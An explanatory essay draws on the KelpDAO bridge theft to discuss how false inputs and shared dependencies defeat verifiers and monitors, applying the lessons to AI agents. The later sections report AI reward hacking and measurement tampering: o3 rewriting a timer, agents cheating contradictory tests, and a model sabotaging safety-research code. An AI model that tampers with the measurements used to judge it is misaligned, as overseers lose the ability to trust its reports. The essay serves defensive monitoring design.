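Two other safeguards worked as designed but didn't prevent the exploit. *The KelpDAO Observation-Layer Exploit* (2026), an analysis by the security company Hypernative, reports that two of the verifier's three signers had to approve each message, and two did. But both relied on the same false data, so the second signature added no evidence. The verifier also had to wait about 42 seconds for Unichain to add 42 more blocks, which guards against a late reversal. The wait didn't expose the false event because the servers that supplied it also reported it as final.

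The attacker deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens on the lending platform Aave and borrowed about $193 million against them. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) estimated that its lenders could lose between $124 million and $230 million, depending on how KelpDAO divided the losses. Aave's own contracts had worked correctly, but its lenders were relying on LayerZero's verifier even though they had never dealt with it.

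The verifier then approved a second forged message, for another 40,000 rsETH. That transfer failed because KelpDAO had noticed the first transfer and frozen the recipient's account. The freeze saved about $100 million but came too late to stop the first transfer, worth $292 million.

### Who chose to rely on one verifier?

LayerZero lets each application decide how many verifiers must approve a message. Its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, blamed KelpDAO for requiring only one. The company said that it and others had advised KelpDAO to use several.

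KelpDAO replied that it had used LayerZero's documented default. *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, by yyctrader, reports that KelpDAO published screenshots in which someone it identified as a LayerZero employee approved the setting. KelpDAO also cited data showing that about 47% of 2,665 active LayerZero applications relied on a single verifier. According to Unchained's *Kelp DAO claims LayerZero approved the setup it blamed*, KelpDAO also claimed that the two companies had reviewed the setting in eight meetings over about two and a half years.

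LayerZero's documentation supports both sides. OAK Research's *KelpDAO Hack* (2026) found that the sample code for new developers used one verifier, while a separate checklist told them not to treat such a set-up as ready for real use. In February 2025, when KelpDAO's partner Aave was considering rsETH for two more blockchains, one of Aave's technical advisers also pointed out the risk of a single verifier.

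In May, LayerZero apologised for letting its verifier act alone on high-value transactions. "We didn't police what our DVN [verifier] was securing," it wrote in a post quoted by The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack*. In its final report later that month, LayerZero added that KelpDAO had once required two verifiers before reducing the number to one. KelpDAO again answered that LayerZero had approved the configuration, according to The Defiant.

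These statements can all be true. KelpDAO may have lowered the number to match the sample code, with the approval of an employee who hadn't read the checklist. The change should be visible on the ledger, but the advice behind it isn't. It is easier to assign responsibility for the other half of the failure, because LayerZero ran the altered servers and wrote the software that fell back on them.

Auditors were unlikely to have caught the problem beforehand. OpenZeppelin, which sells audits and other security services, explains that a contract audit examines the code and usually ignores how the owner has configured outside services. KelpDAO's code was sound. An operator who buys a well-tested AI agent and connects it to a single unverified source is in a similar position.

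### What changed afterwards

LayerZero's verifier no longer signs for applications that require no other verifier. It must also get matching answers from several independent servers with different providers, hosting and locations. The company is writing a second version of the verifier's software and plans to require both versions to approve each message, so that one programming error can't affect both. According to ForkLog, the new default for applications is normally five verifiers and at least three, all of which must agree.

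Requiring more verifiers also creates more ways for the system to stop. If each of five verifiers is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five are available about 95% of the time. An attacker can also halt messages by flooding one verifier. For KelpDAO, a halt of several hours would have done far less damage than the theft, so the verifier should have halted when the outside servers stopped responding. Its fallback instead let an attacker increase the influence of the dishonest servers by attacking the honest ones.

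KelpDAO moved rsETH to Chainlink's messaging system. The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit* reports that Chainlink requires at least 16 independent operators to validate a transfer. That is a large improvement on requiring only one, provided the operators don't all read each chain through the same few servers.

### Message 307 and message 308

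Anybody could have discovered the forgery by comparing two numbers. LayerZero numbers the messages on each route between two chains. As Aave's report points out, Unichain had sent 307 messages to KelpDAO's contract when Ethereum accepted number 308. A chain can't receive a message that the other chain hasn't sent, so at every moment

*messages received ≤ messages sent*

The opposite gap, with more messages sent than received, is harmless. If Unichain has sent 310 messages and Ethereum has received 307, three are probably on their way. To avoid false alarms, a monitor should read the number received first and the number sent second. Both numbers only rise, so a delay between readings can only make the number sent larger. If the monitor still finds 308 received and 307 sent, somebody has forged a message or a server has returned a wrong or outdated number.

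The verifier couldn't have made this comparison reliably, because the altered servers could have reported to it that Unichain had sent 308. LayerZero's monitoring tools could have, because the servers gave them accurate data and Ethereum's side was public. Two minutes passed between the verifier's approval and the release of the tokens. A person would probably have been too slow, but a program that compared the numbers and paused KelpDAO's contract might have prevented the theft.

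A careful attacker could make the message numbers match. Suppose the attacker sends 0.01 rsETH from Unichain as message 308 and makes the verifier sign a version with the amount changed to 116,500. Both chains would then show message 308, so the monitor also has to compare amounts. Hypernative calculated that only about 49 rsETH existed on Unichain at the time, so nobody could have destroyed 116,500 there.

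Such checks are called conservation checks because they rely on a quantity that can't appear from nowhere. A cap on transfer size would also have stopped the forged transfer, which was 327 times larger than any that KelpDAO's contract had received on that route, according to Hypernative. But a cap sometimes blocks a genuine large transfer, while a conservation check blocks only transfers that can't have happened, provided the figures are right and describe the same moment.

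That condition is easy to get wrong. Hypernative states that KelpDAO's contract held 156,874 rsETH before the theft, but Aave's report gives a balance of 116,723 one block earlier. Hypernative seems to have combined balances from different times, since its number is almost exactly the 116,500 stolen tokens plus the 40,373 that the contract held two days later. By then, the attacker had moved some of the stolen rsETH to other chains, which locked it in the contract again.

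### A perfect log of false inputs

An investigator with a complete and unaltered record of everything LayerZero's verifier received that afternoon could not tell from it that the message was fabricated. The record would show that the verifier sent a query about the message, received matching answers from two servers, waited for 42 blocks and signed, following the rules at every step.

A log of an AI agent's inputs has the same limit. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced a decision from what justified it, and note that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. A trace can help show what influenced a decision, but to judge whether an input justified it, somebody has to compare that input with the world or with another record of the world.

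Suppose someone has hacked the network box that carries the thermometer readings in the medicine store. For an hour the agent receives readings of 12 °C, although the room is at 5 °C. It runs the compressor at full power and freezes the insulin. The log shows a sensible response to a warm room, so the owner might conclude that the agent did nothing wrong.

That would be a fair judgment of the agent but not of whoever designed the system. LayerZero's final report admits that the signing service "assumed its RPC layer was honest". The RPC layer is the set of servers the service queried. A program can act reasonably on its inputs even if its designer was unreasonable to give it only those inputs. An insurer who reads only the log will see how the program acted but won't see the flaw in its design.

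The agent's log is much more useful alongside a second record. If the thermometer stores its own readings and shows 5 °C for the hour in which the agent received 12 °C, the reading changed between the thermometer and the agent. Without the agent's log, the owner would know that the insulin froze but not what temperature reading the agent had received.

### Monitors that read what the agent read

Some operators have a second language model review the agent's work before the agent acts. The reviewer usually reads the same instructions, tool results and reasoning that the agent had. It can catch a misread batch number or an ignored rule, but not a false temperature that looks normal, because it has no other reading to compare it with.

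An operator can overestimate a reviewer that relies on the same feed as the agent. Suppose that out of 1,000 decisions, ten are wrong because the agent reasoned badly and ten because it received convincing false data. A reviewer that catches 90% of the reasoning errors and none of the false data leaves 11 wrong decisions. An operator who had tested the reviewer only on reasoning errors would expect just one to remain.

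A reviewer is better at catching false data from the agent's tools when it has independent knowledge of the facts. In Wu and colleagues' financial test, the model that spotted the manipulated data could compare them with what it had learned in training. A model can't use its training to check a reading such as this morning's temperature inside a particular refrigerator.

False data that misleads the agent can also mislead the person overseeing it. If the pharmacist's screen takes its numbers from the hacked network box, the pharmacist will see 12 °C and approve the extra cooling. A person who approves every action based on the agent's summary has even less information, since the summary may leave out whatever looked odd.

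### Monitors that see something else

A monitor that queries the source itself may not solve this problem. LayerZero had one, but the altered servers responded differently depending on where a request came from. They sent the monitor accurate data, so it showed a healthy system while the verifier acted on different data.

The same can happen to an agent on the web. A website can recognise a visitor by its network address, its account or the way its software requests pages, and show that visitor a different page. Shops do this legitimately when they display local prices. A dishonest site could show the medicine store's agent a forged recall notice, while the pharmacist who opens the same address finds an ordinary product page. The store's hacked network box could also send 12 °C to the agent and 5 °C to the pharmacist's screen, and the pharmacist would not know why the compressor was running.

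The monitor therefore needs to know what the agent received. In a simple version, the agent's software stores each question and answer with the time. The monitor sends the same question through another route and compares the two answers. LayerZero says it is developing alerts of this kind that would go off when its verifier's view of a chain differs from that of other observers. OpenZeppelin passes on a volunteer security group's similar advice to treat any mismatch between independent servers as a possible attack.

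The comparison works best when honest answers must be identical. Two honest servers queried about the same numbered block on Unichain must agree exactly. But two visitors to a news site may see different advertisements, and two people who check the price of electricity a minute apart may get different answers. The comparison should therefore cover only the fact that matters, such as the batch number in a recall notice. Otherwise, the pharmacist will soon get used to dismissing alarms.

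Another approach is to make the monitor's questions look like the agent's, so that a dishonest source can't choose to lie only to the agent. If the monitor secretly tests a random 5% of the questions, a source that lies a hundred times will almost certainly be caught. But an attacker who needs to lie only once, as in the KelpDAO theft, has a 95% chance of going undetected. Random tests therefore suit routine readings, but any action that could cause a large loss needs its own comparison beforehand.

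### When the agent can change the measurement

In the cases so far, the false data came from outside. A smart contract can change the price it receives only by trading. An AI agent with tools can sometimes change the reading people use to judge it, and it may do so without an attacker or anything like malice.

Suppose the store's owner trains the agent by rewarding every hour in which the thermometer reads between 2 and 8 °C. The agent can run the compressor, but it can also change the calibration correction that technicians add to the thermometer's raw reading. Lowering the correction by 3 °C earns the reward without using electricity. If the agent tries this by chance during training, the reward will reinforce the behavior, which researchers call measurement tampering.

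*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, contains the best-known version of the problem. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. A plan that allows this would produce a video that looks as good as the video from a plan that protects the diamond.

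To predict the video accurately, the system may have to represent what really happens, including the theft. The problem is to get that knowledge out. Christiano and colleagues imagine training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People grade its answers. Unfortunately, two quite different reporters could get the same grades:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Reporter that says what the system knows | Reporter that says what a viewer would believe |
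|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond openly | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a picture in front of the camera | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If the training examples include only nights without a theft and thefts visible on camera, both reporters score perfectly. If they include the picture and the graders don't notice it, the graders mark the honest reporter down for a correct answer. Most people first propose adding cameras, which makes tampering harder but doesn't help distinguish the two reporters when a plan deceives every camera.

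Searching through many plans makes this worse. Suppose one plan in 10,000 fools all the cameras and gets a perfect score, while plans that don't fool them always score slightly lower. If a system compares ten random plans, there is about a 0.1% chance that any of them fools the cameras. If it compares 100,000, at least one almost certainly will, and the system will choose one of them. Unlike an outside attacker, the system doesn't need to intend to deceive the cameras, because it picks whichever plan scores highest.

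*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, a 2023 paper by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, turned part of the thought experiment into a test. The researchers built four collections of texts, one of them about a simplified vault. Each text described a situation with several measurements. When all the measurements were positive, a detector had to decide whether the desired outcome had occurred or somebody had tampered with the measurements. It could learn from easier cases in which the measurements were known to be right. The best methods beat simple baselines on most of the collections, but none was perfect. The researchers had written the tampering into the examples, so the test measured detection and couldn't show whether a real agent would tamper.

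By 2025, agents were tampering with the measurements used to judge them without being prompted to. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program run faster and instead rewrote the timer so that any program would appear fast. When METR asked the model whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, its answer was no in all ten attempts. In this case, METR could get the knowledge that Christiano and colleagues wanted to extract just by asking. But training the model on its answers to that question might only make them more pleasing.

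*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents cheat by giving them coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so any pass reveals a shortcut. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks. Like the comparison of messages 307 and 308, the benchmark checks for a result that honest work can't produce. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from cheating by editing them, but an agent could still write a program that recognised the tests and returned the expected answers.

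Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) studied what a model learns when tampering earns rewards. Researchers gave a model documents about ways to make test software report success, then trained it on coding tasks where these tricks worked. The model learned the tricks and also began to behave badly elsewhere. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. A false measurement during training may therefore harm a model's behavior beyond the task being measured.

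These models have newer successors, and the figures are weak evidence of how often current agents tamper. The tampering is also easier to detect than in the vault, because a programmer can read the altered timer in the code or time the program with another clock. Researchers can count only the tampering they recognise, so their results can't include the vault's hardest case, a deception that nobody can detect from the available evidence.

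The store's owner can deny the agent access to the calibration settings and to the choice of which thermometer counts, which removes the simplest ways to manipulate the reading. The agent could still direct cold air at the probe, so the owner could also keep another thermometer that the agent can't read and that doesn't affect its reward. If the two thermometers' readings gradually diverge, the agent may be controlling the reading instead of the room's temperature. Once the owner starts rewarding the agent for the hidden thermometer's readings, the agent has a reason to manipulate those too, and the thermometer no longer works as a check.

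### What independence requires

A second source is useful only if the event that corrupts the first one would leave it intact. The KelpDAO theft shows four things that can connect two apparently separate checks:

| What should differ | What went wrong in the KelpDAO theft | A remedy for the medicine store |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The verifier's signers relied on the same false data | A second probe elsewhere in the room |
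| Channel | Flooding the outside servers left only the altered ones | A logger that reports over the mobile network |
| Operator | One company ran the verifier, the altered servers and the monitoring | An outside firm that runs the logger and calls the pharmacist |
| Cause of failure | One developer's stolen access opened both servers | Another make of probe, with its own battery and calibration |

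The two altered servers were in different regions and had no direct connection, so they would have looked independent on a diagram. To find a hidden link between two sources, the owner should ask what single event could make both wrong, such as a stolen password, a failure at a shared supplier or a faulty update to shared software. The alarm should also reach the pharmacist without passing through the agent, which might dismiss it as an error and leave it out.

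Conservation checks give the owner another kind of evidence, because they compare two ends of a process. If suppliers have delivered 400 vials, the pharmacy has dispensed 250 and the store has destroyed 30, then there should be 120 left, which a person can count. If the agent keeps all the records, it can make them agree by mistake or by tampering, so the delivery figures should come from the suppliers and the dispensing figures from the pharmacy.

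A similar calculation works for heat. If 2 kilowatts leak into the cold room and the cooling system removes 2.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity, it needs an average of 0.8 kilowatts of electricity, or about 19 kilowatt-hours a day. If the thermometers show a steady 4 °C but the electricity company's meter records only 3 kilowatt-hours for the day, either the compressor has barely run and the thermometers are wrong, or the meter is wrong. If the meter records 40, the agent may be cooling the room far too much because somebody is warming the probe.

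This balance is much less exact than a count of messages. More heat gets in on a hot day or through an open door, so the owner has to allow a margin, and a small error within it can go unnoticed. A compressor that has lost its coolant can also use a normal amount of electricity without cooling anything. The meter is still useful because an intruder in the building's network can't change the electricity company's records.

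Some claims can't be checked against a second measurement. Reconciling vial counts or heat readings, for example, can't show whether a batch is contaminated. To verify a recall notice, the pharmacist has to call the manufacturer, using the number on an old invoice rather than the one in the notice.
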